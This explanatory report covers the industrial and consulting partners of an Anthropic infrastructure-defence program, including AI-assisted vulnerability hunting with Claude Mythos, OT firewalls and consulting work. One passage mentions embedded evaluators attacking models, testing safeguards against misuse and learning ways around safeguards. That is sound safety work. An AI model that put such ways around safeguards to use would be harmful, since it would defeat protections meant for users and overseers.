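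Hitachi became a founding partner of the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October. Constantin reports that it promised to join the program's working groups and share its expertise in OT. Neither Hitachi nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly who belongs to these groups, what they discuss or whether they will publish anything.

The groups could plausibly work on how to test a patch without disrupting a utility, a question that Sabin found unanswered at the launch. Hitachi would contribute a lot, since it has to update control centres that cannot simply shut down. But some of the partners compete. For instance, Hitachi may hesitate to discuss weaknesses in its grid equipment in front of Nozomi because its competitor Mitsubishi Electric owns Nozomi.

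RYT9's *Hitachi จับมือ Anthropic ยกระดับความปลอดภัยทางไซเบอร์ รับมือความเสี่ยงจาก AI*, a Thai news report, relays Hitachi's broader stated aim for the program, which is to strengthen cyber defences by combining Claude with products and services for infrastructure. This may mean Hitachi will build Claude into more of its own products, but the report names none.

### Searching Hitachi's code with Claude Mythos

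On 28 July, less than two months after joining Glasswing, Hitachi (2026) published its first results. It had applied Mythos to more than 100 use cases across the group and found potentially severe vulnerabilities that its existing security tools had missed. Some of the code it examined was in public APIs, the interfaces through which other programs connect.

The clearest gain was in threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a system before looking for particular flaws. An analyst traces where data enters the software, which parts trust each other and what an attacker could gain from each. For programs with millions of lines of code, this took a few hours with Mythos, down from the several weeks Hitachi's specialists and developers used to need.

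Hitachi built a harness to search the code for flaws. The harness is software that guides AI agents through the steps a security expert would follow and lets them try an idea, check the result and try again. When Mythos found a possible flaw, it wrote a proof of concept (a procedure for exploiting the flaw) and code to test it on the running software. A working exploit gave the developers good evidence that the flaw was real, whereas older AI tools had left them with long lists of possible flaws to check by hand.

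This approach probably suits control-centre software better than PLC firmware. Hitachi can safely attack a copy of a server program in a laboratory, whereas testing firmware properly usually requires the device itself. The copy may still behave differently from a control centre that has been connected to hundreds of substations for years.

Hiroaki Koiwa, who heads the Cyber Center of Excellence, said that human expertise "remains essential for final assessments and risk decisions". Someone has to judge, for example, whether a flaw that an attacker could use only from inside the control room justifies an urgent update.

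The results are encouraging but incomplete. Hitachi did not publish how many flaws it found, how many it had fixed or which products it examined, so it is unclear whether Network Manager was among them. It reported better accuracy but gave no false-alarm rate. Hitachi also has a commercial interest in a good result, because it plans to use what it learned in HMAX.

The time saved is easier to believe, partly because Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported a similar drop from weeks to hours when it used Claude to reconstruct attacks. But Hitachi's figure covers only the threat modelling. As with Rockwell's controllers, Hitachi then has to write and test a patch, and each customer has to find time to install it.

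### The agreements with OpenAI and Google Cloud

Within weeks of its May partnership with Anthropic, Hitachi also agreed to work on security with two of Anthropic's competitors. The agreement with Google Cloud, announced on 9 June (クラウド Watch, *日立とGoogle Cloud、フィジカルAIの社会実装とセキュリティ領域で戦略的アライアンスを拡大*, 2026), expanded an alliance that began in May 2024 (Hitachi, 2026). The Cyber Center of Excellence will help supply customers with Google's security products, including Wiz, which looks for risks in cloud systems, and with advice on cyber threats from Mandiant.

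On 17 June, Hitachi (2026) announced an expansion of its work with OpenAI. Hitachi plans to obtain OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for approved defenders, and the same centre will test the models on systems that Hitachi provides. Engineers from both companies will also use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to analyse old business software and help replace it, starting with financial institutions.

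| AI company | Security work on Hitachi's own systems | Main work for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Finding and fixing flaws with Claude Mythos | Claude in HMAX |
| Google Cloud | Google Security Operations, already in use at group companies worldwide | Google's security products, and Gemini in HMAX |
| OpenAI | Finding and fixing flaws, once Hitachi has access to the models | Replacing old software with the help of Codex |

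Anthropic's relationship with Hitachi is not exclusive. Its work with Hitachi overlaps with OpenAI's in searching for vulnerabilities and with Google's in HMAX. In July, Hitachi also agreed with the chip company NVIDIA to develop software that coordinates many AI agents in factories and infrastructure (Hitachi, 2026).

Using several suppliers lets Hitachi check the same code with two models, which may find different flaws, and continue working if one company raises its prices or withdraws a model. The Cyber Center of Excellence is also well placed to compare Mythos with OpenAI's models on infrastructure software. A comparison would be useful to every utility, but the center has not published one. The main disadvantage is that more outside companies may handle sensitive code, so Hitachi has to control access by more of them.

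A utility that buys security services from Hitachi therefore does not necessarily get Claude. The June agreement gives Google the more direct route to Hitachi's security customers. Hitachi says that Hitachi Cyber's managed security service includes Nozomi's monitoring platform.

### What a Japanese partner adds

Hitachi is the only founding partner with its headquarters in Japan, although Nozomi has a Japanese owner. Hitachi's most obvious contribution is the number of systems it can reach. Toshiaki Tokunaga, its chief executive, said in the OpenAI announcement that about 15,000 of the company's systems for essential services were running in Japan alone. An American monitoring company would struggle to gain access to that many, and it could not repair Hitachi's code without Hitachi's help.

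When Hitachi fixes a flaw in Network Manager for a Japanese grid company, the fix may also help users in other countries, if they run the same part of the software. CenterPoint Energy, an American utility, and Oslo Airport both use Network Manager, and DEMCO uses it in Louisiana to restore power after storms.

Hitachi also has experience with the Japanese government's approach to defence. Hitachi's *Building trust in an interconnected world* describes how Japan's Active Cyber Defense Act encourages the state and private companies to defend systems together. That experience could help the working groups avoid advice that only makes sense under American rules, such as the 35-day limit for evaluating patches on the North American grid.

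Working across borders may also cause delays. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for its top tier of access, which covers mock attacks on power grids. If the same rules apply to founding partners, a Japanese utility that wants Hitachi to test its control centre in this way may have to wait for a decision in Washington.

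## CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks: protecting computers and network boundaries

Attackers targeting a plant's controllers often start on an office computer. Office staff open email and files from strangers, and the passwords on their machines may also work for remote access to the plant. The attacker at the Monterrey water utility began in the office network, and in most of the incidents Dragos has handled, attackers used stolen logins for remote access. Security companies that mainly protect offices can therefore stop some attacks on plants before they reach industrial equipment.

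CrowdStrike, based in Austin, Texas, makes Falcon, a family of products that first protected endpoints, which are devices such as laptops and servers. Palo Alto Networks, based in Santa Clara, California, is best known for its firewalls, which control traffic between networks. It claims more than 70,000 customers (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). Neither company appears to have published a statement about its role as a founding partner.

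### What the Falcon sensor records

Falcon relies on a sensor, a small program that runs on each protected computer. When CrowdStrike started in 2011, the leading security products did their analysis on the computer itself and used a lot of its resources. CrowdStrike kept its sensor light and moved much of the analysis to the cloud, according to Faster Than Normal's *8.5 Million Blue Screens*.

The sensor records which programs start, what started them, which files they change, which machines they contact and who logs in. Suppose a billing clerk at a water utility opens an invoice attached to an email. The document starts a command-line tool that downloads a second program, and that program copies passwords from the computer's memory. A few minutes later, someone uses an engineer's password to log in to the server that connects to the plant. Administrators use command-line tools every day,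 but opening an invoice doesn't normally start one. Falcon looks for suspicious sequences like this, so it can detect an attack even when the malware is new.

The sensor can stop a malicious program immediately. It also sends its records to the cloud, where CrowdStrike compares them with activity at other customers and with the habits of known attackers. CrowdStrike's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports a trillion events a day and more than 280 tracked attacker groups. An attack on a bank could help expose the same intruder at a water utility the next day. Most of these records presumably come from ordinary business computers, so Dragos' narrower research is probably more useful once an intruder reaches the controllers.

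If an attack looks serious, an analyst can isolate the computer. The sensor then blocks every network connection except the one to CrowdStrike. This cuts off the intruder but lets the analyst keep investigating. Isolating an office computer may mean a clerk loses an afternoon's work, but isolating a control server could leave staff unable to see or operate their pumps. A utility may prefer that Falcon only raise alerts on such machines, and let someone who knows the process decide whether to isolate them.

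### Which plant computers can run it

Falcon can run on many of the Windows and Linux computers in a plant, which may include the engineering workstation, the historian, the control server and the server through which outside engineers log in. It can also run on an HMI that is an ordinary computer, but many HMIs are sealed panels with their own firmware.

Falcon may be difficult to install even on a suitable computer. Some plant computers run versions of Windows that Microsoft stopped supporting long ago, and the maker of the control software may not have approved Falcon. CrowdStrike's 2021 partnership with Rockwell was partly meant to help with installation. The sensor also needs a route to CrowdStrike's cloud, which a plant with a well-separated network would normally provide through a server in the buffer zone. Without a connection, the sensor can still block some attacks, but analysts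 cannot see its records or isolate the machine remotely.

Most PLCs cannot run Falcon. Falcon needs a general-purpose operating system, while a PLC usually runs the manufacturer's own firmware on a small processor. A PLC also has to read its sensors and update its outputs on schedule, and extra software could delay that cycle. Also, usually only the manufacturer can add software to a PLC, as with Nozomi's Arc Embedded.

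Falcon would therefore have done little against the July 2026 attacks in which intruders reached PLCs directly through cellular modems, without passing through a protected computer. Falcon is more useful against an intruder who has to go through the engineering workstation.

### The faulty update of July 2024

Security software can also stop operations when there is no attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon sensors on Windows, which crashed about 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

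The crashes were so severe because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a failure stops the whole computer. When an ordinary program fails, usually only that program closes. Running in the kernel lets the sensor observe other programs and makes it harder for malware to switch off.

The update was a small file of detection rules called Channel File 291. CrowdStrike could send such files to customers several times a day without releasing a new version of the sensor. One type of rule used 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the mismatch had caused no trouble. A new rule in the July file needed the actual value. The sensor tried to read it from memory past the end of the 20 it had, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software should have rejected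 the file, but a bug let it through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of those already affected crashed again each time they started. Staff often had to go to each machine, start it in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key. George Kurtz, the chief executive, apologised on the company's next earnings call and said its engineers had developed automated ways to speed up recovery (AllMind's *Q2 2025 CrowdStrike Holdings Inc Earnings Call*).

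CrowdStrike then changed the sensor to check that a piece of information exists before trying to read it. The company now tests new rules more widely and releases them in stages, starting with its own computers, so that a fault should appear before it reaches most customers. Customers can also choose how soon to receive new rules. Before 2024 they could delay new versions of the sensor, but files like Channel File 291 went to everyone at once.

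In a plant, a similar crash would not directly stop the PLCs, which keep running their stored programs. But staff could lose their screens and the ability to change set points until someone restored the computers. A utility can reduce this risk by sending new rules to office computers a day before the control room. The control room would then be a day behind in detecting new attacks, which is probably a reasonable trade for a plant with few people to repair its computers.

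### How a firewall divides the office from the plant

A firewall filters traffic between computers, so it can protect devices that cannot run a sensor. An administrator groups the machines into zones, such as the office and the control room, and writes rules for what may pass between them. For example, a rule might let the historian send data to the buffer zone. The firewall drops any traffic the rules do not allow.

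Older firewalls filter traffic mainly by address and port number, which indicates the service a message is meant for. Palo Alto Networks' firewalls also examine the content to identify the protocol in use. They recognise industrial protocols, including Modbus, and can distinguish a request to read a value from a command to change one. A utility can therefore let an office reporting computer read a tank's level but block it from changing the set point.

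Guardian and the Dragos Platform would detect the same attempt in a copy of the traffic, but usually after the command had reached the PLC. A firewall can block the attempt because the real traffic passes through it. This also makes a firewall riskier to install than a passive sensor, since a badly written rule may block a legitimate command and a hardware failure may cut the connection. An owner would normally put firewalls between areas of the plant, not on the fast connection between a PLC and its pump.

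### Shielding a device that nobody can patch

The same position lets a firewall protect a device with a known flaw. Many attacks on a flaw require the attacker to send a message of a particular form. If the firewall recognises that form, it can drop the message before it reaches the device. Palo Alto Networks calls this compensating control "virtual patching", although the device itself does not change.

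In principle, a firewall that knew the correct message length could protect Rockwell's Logix controllers from their message-length flaw by dropping the faulty messages. A plant could use this protection for months while it waited for an outage. It is unclear whether Palo Alto Networks has released a rule for this flaw.

On 19 August, Palo Alto Networks launched its own scheme to produce such rules, the Frontier AI Critical Defense Program. Anthropic joined it seven weeks before launching its similarly named program. OpenAI, Mitsubishi Electric and EPRI, a research institute for the energy industry, joined too, and Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory were already working with Palo Alto Networks on OT research. The scheme has three steps, which Palo Alto Networks' *Frontier AI* describes:

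1. A manufacturer tells Palo Alto Networks about a flaw under an embargo, before the public knows of it.
2. Palo Alto Networks writes a rule that blocks attacks on the flaw and sends it to customers' firewalls.
3. The firewalls record any attempts to use the flaw, and the manufacturer receives anonymised data about them.

The data could show a manufacturer with many flaws to fix which ones attackers are already using.

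The embargo matters because an attacker who works out which messages the firewall's rules block has a good clue to the device's flaw. Palo Alto Networks promises to protect sensitive details but has not explained how it disguises the rules.

Virtual patching works only when the attack passes through the firewall. It would not stop an attacker who reached a PLC through a forgotten modem, or a contractor's infected laptop on the same part of the network as the PLC. Encryption may also hide the attack from the firewall. And when a PLC accepts any correctly formed command, there is no faulty message to recognise, so the owner has to decide which computers may send commands.

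The customer also needs a suitable Palo Alto Networks firewall, which users of Rockwell's Fortinet-based service may not have. Palo Alto Networks did not mention a free version for small utilities in its announcement. Judging by what the company already sells, virtual patching is probably the most useful thing it could bring to Anthropic's program, because patching this way helps plants that cannot stop their equipment.

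### What CrowdStrike found with Mythos

As launch partners of Project Glasswing, both companies had access to Claude Mythos Preview from the start. CrowdStrike used it to examine 43 open-source products written by others, including browsers, databases and cryptographic libraries. According to CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* (2026), the search took days and produced more than 2,400 findings, of which 26% were rated high or critical. About half of the confirmed findings came with a working exploit.

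The models CrowdStrike tested at first produced thousands of possible flaws, most of which were theoretical, out of an attacker's reach or impossible to reproduce. The company built a harness, like Hitachi's, that limited the search to code an attacker could reach and then tested whether each flaw was real. The false-alarm rate was close to 80% with a generic approach and about 20% with the harness.

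CrowdStrike concluded that the harness mattered more than the choice of model. That conclusion suits a company that sells security software built around other companies' models. CrowdStrike used the same class of model both times, so its comparison does not show how well a weaker model would have done in the same harness. Still, cutting the share of false alarms from four in five to one in five would save reviewers a lot of time.

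The total of 2,400 is less certain. CrowdStrike had not finished checking the findings with the software's maintainers, and it described its severity ratings as provisional. If the 20% rate applied to the whole list, about 480 findings would be wrong.

CrowdStrike does not appear to have published a count of the flaws Mythos found in Falcon. The count would be valuable after the 2024 outage because Falcon runs in the kernel of millions of computers, where a flaw could do serious damage.

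### What Palo Alto Networks found, and a dispute about the count

On 13 May, Palo Alto Networks reported the first full scan of its own code, which covered more than 130 products and found 75 flaws. The company grouped them under 26 CVEs, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities; a typical month has fewer than five. It had already fixed the important flaws in its cloud services, and patches were available for the products that customers run themselves.

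The results cannot be credited to Mythos alone, because Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) also lists Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models the company tested, and does not separate the results by model. Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, said the Anthropic and OpenAI models were similarly powerful but tended to find different kinds of flaws (Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026)). That difference supports Hitachi's decision to use more than one supplier.

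The models were also good at combining flaws. In several cases, Palo Alto Networks might not have disclosed each flaw on its own, but together they gave an attacker a serious way in. Digital Today reports the company's claim that three weeks of analysis with AI matched a year of manual work. Klarich stressed that people had spent a lot of time building the harness.

| | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
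|---|---|---|
| Software searched | 43 open-source products | More than 130 of its own products |
| AI models | Mythos Preview | Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Result | More than 2,400 findings, some still unchecked | 75 confirmed flaws |
| False alarms | About 20% with the harness | About 30% on average |
| Working exploits | About half of confirmed findings | More than 70% of attempts in internal tests |

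The figures do not show which company did better, because the companies searched different software and may have counted false alarms differently. Neither reported searching PLC firmware or control-room software, so the results provide little evidence about flaws in industrial equipment.

The security blog flyingpenguin checked Palo Alto Networks' claims against the company's own list of advisories and found 23 CVEs for that day instead of 26. None were critical, and three were rated high. Three of the 23 were in a product line acquired with CyberArk, although Palo Alto Networks had said its total excluded CyberArk. The blog also found five numbers missing from the advisory numbering, so the company may have held some advisories back. The total was well above the usual number, whatever the exact count.

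flyingpenguin also argues that ordinary code-checking tools have found flaws of these kinds for 20 years. That is true of the kinds, but these particular flaws had survived whatever checks the company used before. The blog did not run such a tool on the same code, so it cannot show that one would have found them.

The blog's most serious point is that the AI scan missed a critical flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software. The flaw, which was not in the count, let an outsider take full control of a firewall without a password if a particular login page was exposed. Palo Alto Networks disclosed on 5 May that attackers were exploiting it, but did not release a patch until 13 May. The company's researchers traced the first attempt to 9 April and a successful break-in to about a week later. The scan may have missed the flaw, but Palo Alto Networks began testing Mythos only two days before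 the first attempt and has not published when it scanned that part of the code.

An intruder who controls the firewall between a utility's office and its plant can change the firewall's rules and may be able to reach the controllers behind it. The utility therefore has to patch its firewalls quickly, even though an update may briefly cut the connection to the plant. Anthropic cited Palo Alto Networks' release, which had over five times the usual number of patches, as evidence that fixes were reaching customers faster.

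Palo Alto Networks estimated in May that defenders had three to five months before attackers widely gained similar AI abilities, but it did not explain how it made the estimate. That period ended by mid-October. American agencies warned in August of AI-written tools for attacking Siemens PLCs, but the warning does not establish that the attackers had a model as capable as Mythos.

### Claude inside their products

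CrowdStrike announced on 30 April that it was adding Claude Opus 4.7 to three parts of Falcon. One finds vulnerabilities and ranks them by risk, another automates steps in responding to an attack, and the third, Charlotte AI AgentWorks, lets customers build their own AI agents. CrowdStrike (2026) also said it was a verified participant in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. CrowdStrike therefore had access through that program before the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program began, but the same terms may not apply to its work in the newer program.

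Opus 4.7 is also available through Project QuiltWorks, a CrowdStrike coalition that helps organisations find and fix flaws. CrowdStrike says the coalition brings in consultancies and uses Falcon's data to work out which flaws an attacker could reach. When QuiltWorks began, Glasswing's terms kept Mythos out of it, according to CRN's *How CrowdStrike Is Helping The Industry To Withstand AI-Driven Vulnerability Deluge*. Anthropic has since changed its access rules, so that restriction may no longer apply.

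Since September, CrowdStrike and Anthropic have also worked together on sales. CrowdStrike (2026) announced that Anthropic's customers would be able to buy Falcon with money they had already committed to spend with Anthropic. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* points out that this is a purchasing arrangement, not a product. The deal does not improve a utility's security. The headline is a little unfair, though, since CrowdStrike had announced Claude for Falcon in April.

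The technical part of the announcement could matter more. Security staff can describe a task in ordinary language, and AgentWorks builds an agent for it that they can run from within Claude. CrowdStrike says customers can limit an agent's permissions and require a person to approve its actions. For instance, a plant could let an agent gather login records from an engineering workstation but require approval before it isolates the workstation.

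Palo Alto Networks' consulting team, Unit 42, adopted Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, for a service that finds and repairs customers' security weaknesses (Palo Alto Networks' *Enhancing AI-Driven Defense with Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.7* (2026)). Customers can also choose Claude for some of the agents in Cortex, the company's software for security teams. A menu the company published in June listed two Claude models and two of Google's Gemini models, with a Gemini model selected. One of the Cortex agents manages firewalls, so a plant would want a person to check any rule the agent proposed, because a bad rule could block a command to a pump.

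Both companies also sell protection for organisations that use Claude. CrowdStrike says Falcon can collect records of what employees do with Claude and show them beside other security data. Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS checks a prompt before Claude answers, and Claude blocks the prompt if it breaks the customer's rules (Palo Alto Networks (2026)). A utility might use Prisma AIRS to stop an engineer from pasting a network plan or a controller's password into a chat. Falcon's records would help the utility find out what someone had already shared.

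## Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and Booz Allen: assessment, repair and government work

Four of the founding partners are consultancies, namely Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and Booz Allen Hamilton (which Anthropic lists as Booz Allen). A utility with good firewalls and monitoring software can still be poorly protected, because someone has to decide where to put them, which flaws to fix first and when the plant can stop. Large operators often hire a consultancy for this work.

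The four firms' existing work is the best guide to their likely roles in the program, because neither Sabin nor CyberScoop quotes any of them on what they will do.

### Inside a consulting project

Suppose an electricity company hires a consultancy to review the security of a hydroelectric station. PLCs at the station control the gates that let water into the turbines, and a distant control centre sets how much power the station produces. A project like this can take months. Firms organise the work differently, but it generally involves six tasks.

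The consultants first survey the site. They read the network diagrams, interview the operators and walk through the station, opening cabinets and checking what each cable connects. The walk is slow, but it can reveal equipment missing from the diagrams, such as a modem that a turbine supplier installed years ago to diagnose faults. The consultants can also record copies of network traffic and collect the controllers' configuration files.

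Next they rank the risks with the engineers who run the station. The consultants may know how an intruder could reach the gate controller, but they rely on the engineers to explain what would happen if the gates opened at the wrong moment. Together they judge each risk by how bad the result would be and how easily an attacker could cause it. The forgotten modem might rank near the top, and a severe flaw in a computer that only displays visitor information might rank near the bottom.

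The consultants then redesign the network. They might put the gate controllers in their own zone, disconnect the modem and route outside engineers' connections through a server in the buffer zone. Before a new firewall blocks anything, they can run it for several weeks in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. This may show that the new rules would stop a legitimate command that operators send once a month.

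Some repairs require the turbines to stop, so the consultants have to fit them into the maintenance schedule. If the station has one 12-hour stop in spring, the mechanics will probably have booked most of it already. Each repair needs a time estimate, a tested backup and a deadline after which the team restores the old version. Any repair that doesn't fit has to wait for the next stop, with a compensating control in the meantime. This planning partly answers Sabin's question about how partners will install fixes without disrupting utilities.

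The company also needs to rehearse an incident. In a tabletop exercise, the consultants describe an attack step by step, and the operators, managers and IT staff explain what they would do. If the control centre's screens freeze and the gates begin to open, for example, someone has to know who may order a shutdown, and someone on the night shift has to know how to close the gates by hand. These exercises can expose simple problems, such as an emergency contact list stored only on a server that the attacker has locked in the scenario.

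Finally, the consultants help the company document its compliance with security rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for the region's high-voltage grid, larger power stations and main control centres. Companies classify their systems as high, medium or low impact, according to how much an attack on them could harm the grid. The table lists some of the duties for the more important systems.

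| Task | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| Evaluate new security patches | Every 35 days |
| Check that everyone with access has authorization | Every quarter |
| Assess vulnerabilities | Every 15 months |
| Test the plan for responding to an incident | Every 15 months |
| Carry out a hands-on vulnerability test (high-impact systems only) | Every 36 months |

An auditor will want dated evidence of each, so a company that did the work but lost the records can still fail the audit. A company can also have complete records and weak security, especially if it treats its low-impact sites as unimportant because the rules require less of them. Most local distribution lines and all water utilities fall outside the NERC standards.

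An AI model could probably help most with reading through records. A large utility may have thousands of firewall rules, many of them written for equipment that no longer exists, and a model can compare them with the current inventory much faster than a person can. It could also check that inventory against manufacturers' warnings, invent scenarios for an exercise or draft compliance records. People would still have to open the equipment cabinets and persuade plant managers to extend maintenance stops.

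Consultants are expensive, and much of the cost is their time on site. If Claude shortens the paperwork, a firm could lower its price, survey more thoroughly for the same fee, or keep the savings. Even a cheaper project may be more than a small waterworks can afford, and Anthropic's credits for state and local governments cover Claude, not a consultant's visit.

### Accenture

Accenture, based in Dublin, appears to have the closest ties to Anthropic of the four. It built its industrial security practice partly by buying other companies, including Revolutionary Security in 2020, an American firm that tested and designed security for both offices and plants. Its majority stake in Dragos, announced in September 2026, gives it a much larger position in OT. Accenture's consultants can now survey a plant and recommend Dragos's monitoring software.

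Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude, less than 5% of Accenture's workforce. The group first targeted regulated fields such as banking, health care and the public sector, not operational technology in particular.

By September 2026, Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Experience with a coding tool helps in repairing the ordinary software around a plant, such as a program that copies production data to the office network. It helps less with firmware, which normally only the manufacturer can change.

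On 18 September, three days before the Dragos deal, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, instead of testing finished models from outside. It can watch a model develop during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

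This could help Accenture's security consultants if Faculty passes on general lessons. A consultant who knows how Claude tends to fail would be better at deciding which jobs in a plant it shouldn't be given. But evaluators also learn things that Anthropic has good reason to keep secret, such as ways around a safeguard, and Accenture would need to keep those from its consultants. In September, no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

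### Deloitte

Deloitte gained much of its industrial expertise in 2021 by buying aeCyberSolutions, an American business specialising in industrial control system security. Its best-known method, CyberPHA, adapts a safety study that chemical plants and refineries have used for decades. In the ordinary study, engineers examine the plant piece by piece and ask what would happen if, for example, a valve stuck open. They then check what would prevent an accident, such as an alarm or an automatic shutdown.

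In the ordinary study, analysts usually assume that these protections fail independently. If a valve sticks once in 10 years and its alarm fails once in 100 tests, both failures together should be very rare. But an attacker who reaches the control network may be able to open the valve and silence the alarm at once. Analysts therefore use CyberPHA to identify which protections an intruder could defeat together and which would still work, such as a mechanical relief valve.

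This method suits a hazardous process better than a simple list of vulnerabilities because it leads engineers to the few devices that can keep an intruder from causing an accident. It also takes a lot of their time. Claude could draft the first list of scenarios from the plant's drawings, but the engineers would have to check it carefully, since a scenario missing from the list may never come up in the meeting.

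Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees worldwide and certify 15,000 of them in its use. The offer covered Deloitte's whole workforce, including accountants and tax advisers, so it gives little indication of how many security specialists use Claude. Deloitte later joined the Claude Partner Network, Anthropic's program for firms that help other organisations adopt its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* describes Deloitte as an "enterprise AI deployment partner".

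In the same month as Deloitte's Claude announcement, its Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references. The firm had used an OpenAI model to help produce the report. The case illustrates the risk of using AI to help write documents that few people read closely, though it did not involve Claude or OT. If a compliance record describes a firewall test that nobody carried out, the mistake may go unnoticed until an auditor asks for the evidence or an intruder gets through.

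### PwC

PwC has published a good deal about its collaboration with Anthropic, most of it about office work. On 24 February 2026, it announced that the two companies would work together on AI tools for finance and health care (PwC, 2026). A larger agreement followed on 14 May, under which PwC will train and certify 30,000 employees on Claude and set up a joint Center of Excellence with Anthropic (PwC, 2026).

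SiliconANGLE's *PwC expands Anthropic alliance, will train 30,000 staff on Claude* (2026) specifies that the 30,000 staff are in the United States. PwC has more than 364,000 employees in 136 countries, so about one in 12 will be trained. PwC is also introducing Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a tool for general office work, starting with its American teams and then expanding to other countries. A new group in PwC's finance practice will build its services around Claude.

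Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology, execute deals* (2026) describes the deployment's main purpose as replacing systems designed before AI. The two firms put the burden of such systems at more than $2 trillion. Operational technology (OT) also has ageing equipment, but this solution is harder to apply there. A company can run a new billing system beside the old one for a month and compare the results, but two controllers can't both operate the same pump.

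PwC advises industrial companies on security, and its auditing experience could help with compliance work. A utility may have good procedures but poor proof that anyone follows them, and auditors are used to looking for that proof. It is less clear how much of PwC's Claude training will reach the consultants who visit plants. The May agreement sets a target for the number of people trained but, judging by its main elements, none for security work.

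PwC also sells other companies' AI, so its clients may end up with a model from one of Anthropic's competitors. In April it set up a centre for Google's Gemini models (PwC (2026)), and on the day Anthropic launched the program, PwC announced an alliance with the Canadian AI company Cohere. The alliance begins in Canada, according to WebWire's *Cohere and PwC partner to accelerate secure enterprise AI adoption*.

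### Booz Allen

Unlike the other three, Booz Allen, based in McLean, Virginia, has long earned nearly all its money from the US government. Its revenue for April to June 2026 was $2.8 billion, 4.2% less than a year earlier, and it had a backlog of $39 billion in future work (Edwards (2026), in *Booz Allen Posts $2.8B in Q1 FY 2027 Revenue*). That backlog equals about three and a half years of revenue at the current rate.

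Anthropic has not specified which government systems it wants the Cyber Mission to protect, but many government systems include OT. Federal agencies operate large dams, and military bases often have their own water and power networks. Ordinary government offices may depend on networked ventilation and door locks. Booz Allen already works for many agencies that own such systems and has staff with the security clearances to enter their buildings.

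It also has experience with the kind of inventory that OT defence requires. In 2018 it won a contract worth about $1 billion under the government's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme to help several federal agencies find out what was on their networks and fix weaknesses, though that work mainly concerned office IT.

In 2016, Booz Allen published a detailed study of the OT attacks that cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. The intruders stole passwords from the power companies' office networks, entered the control systems through remote-access connections and opened circuit breakers from the operators' screens. They also damaged equipment that linked the control centres to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. Consultants can still use that sequence almost unchanged in a tabletop exercise.

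Booz Allen sells its security software under the name Vellox. *Booz Allen Adds Vellox Ranger to AI Cyber Defense Suite* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Vellox Ranger, which uses AI to detect threats, went on general sale to governments and businesses in July. Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* relays the company's case for such tools, which is that in 2025 attackers who had broken into one computer took less than 30 minutes on average to move to others, and only seconds in the fastest cases.

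That figure comes from a company selling faster response, and it appears to describe networks in general, not OT. Still, an intruder who can cross an office network in half an hour may reach the server that connects to the plant before an on-call engineer starts responding. A properly separated control network would slow the intruder down without anyone having to react.

According to ExecutiveBiz, Garrettson Blight, Booz Allen's vice president for military cyber work, thinks defence centres need AI agents that can investigate alerts, adjust technical policies and act on their own. This may be sensible in an office network, but a mistaken firewall rule can do far more harm in a power station. The same product may therefore need different permissions on each side of the buffer zone.

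Booz Allen is also trying to win more private customers. In February it agreed to buy Defy Security, which sells cybersecurity products and services to companies. Booz Allen (2026) named energy and manufacturing among the industries the combined business would serve. The acquisition could help it win work from privately owned utilities, although most of its reputation still comes from government work.

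Booz Allen's best-documented partnership with an AI developer is with OpenAI. The two companies agreed in June to supply AI for defence and national security (Lyons-Burt (2026), in *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*). Booz Allen's place in Anthropic's program therefore does not mean that it has chosen Claude for its military customers, which would have been a risky choice in early 2026.

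### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and defence and intelligence staff used Claude on classified networks through the software company Palantir. The relationship broke down in early 2026, when the two sides renegotiated their contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

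Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence but did not think current models were reliable enough for them.

The Pentagon objected to any supplier setting such limits, saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (Fortune, 2026). This objection has some merit, because a military cannot easily plan around software whose maker may object to a mission. But Anthropic had proposed its limits during contract negotiations, and the Pentagon could have rejected them and bought another model without declaring the company a danger.

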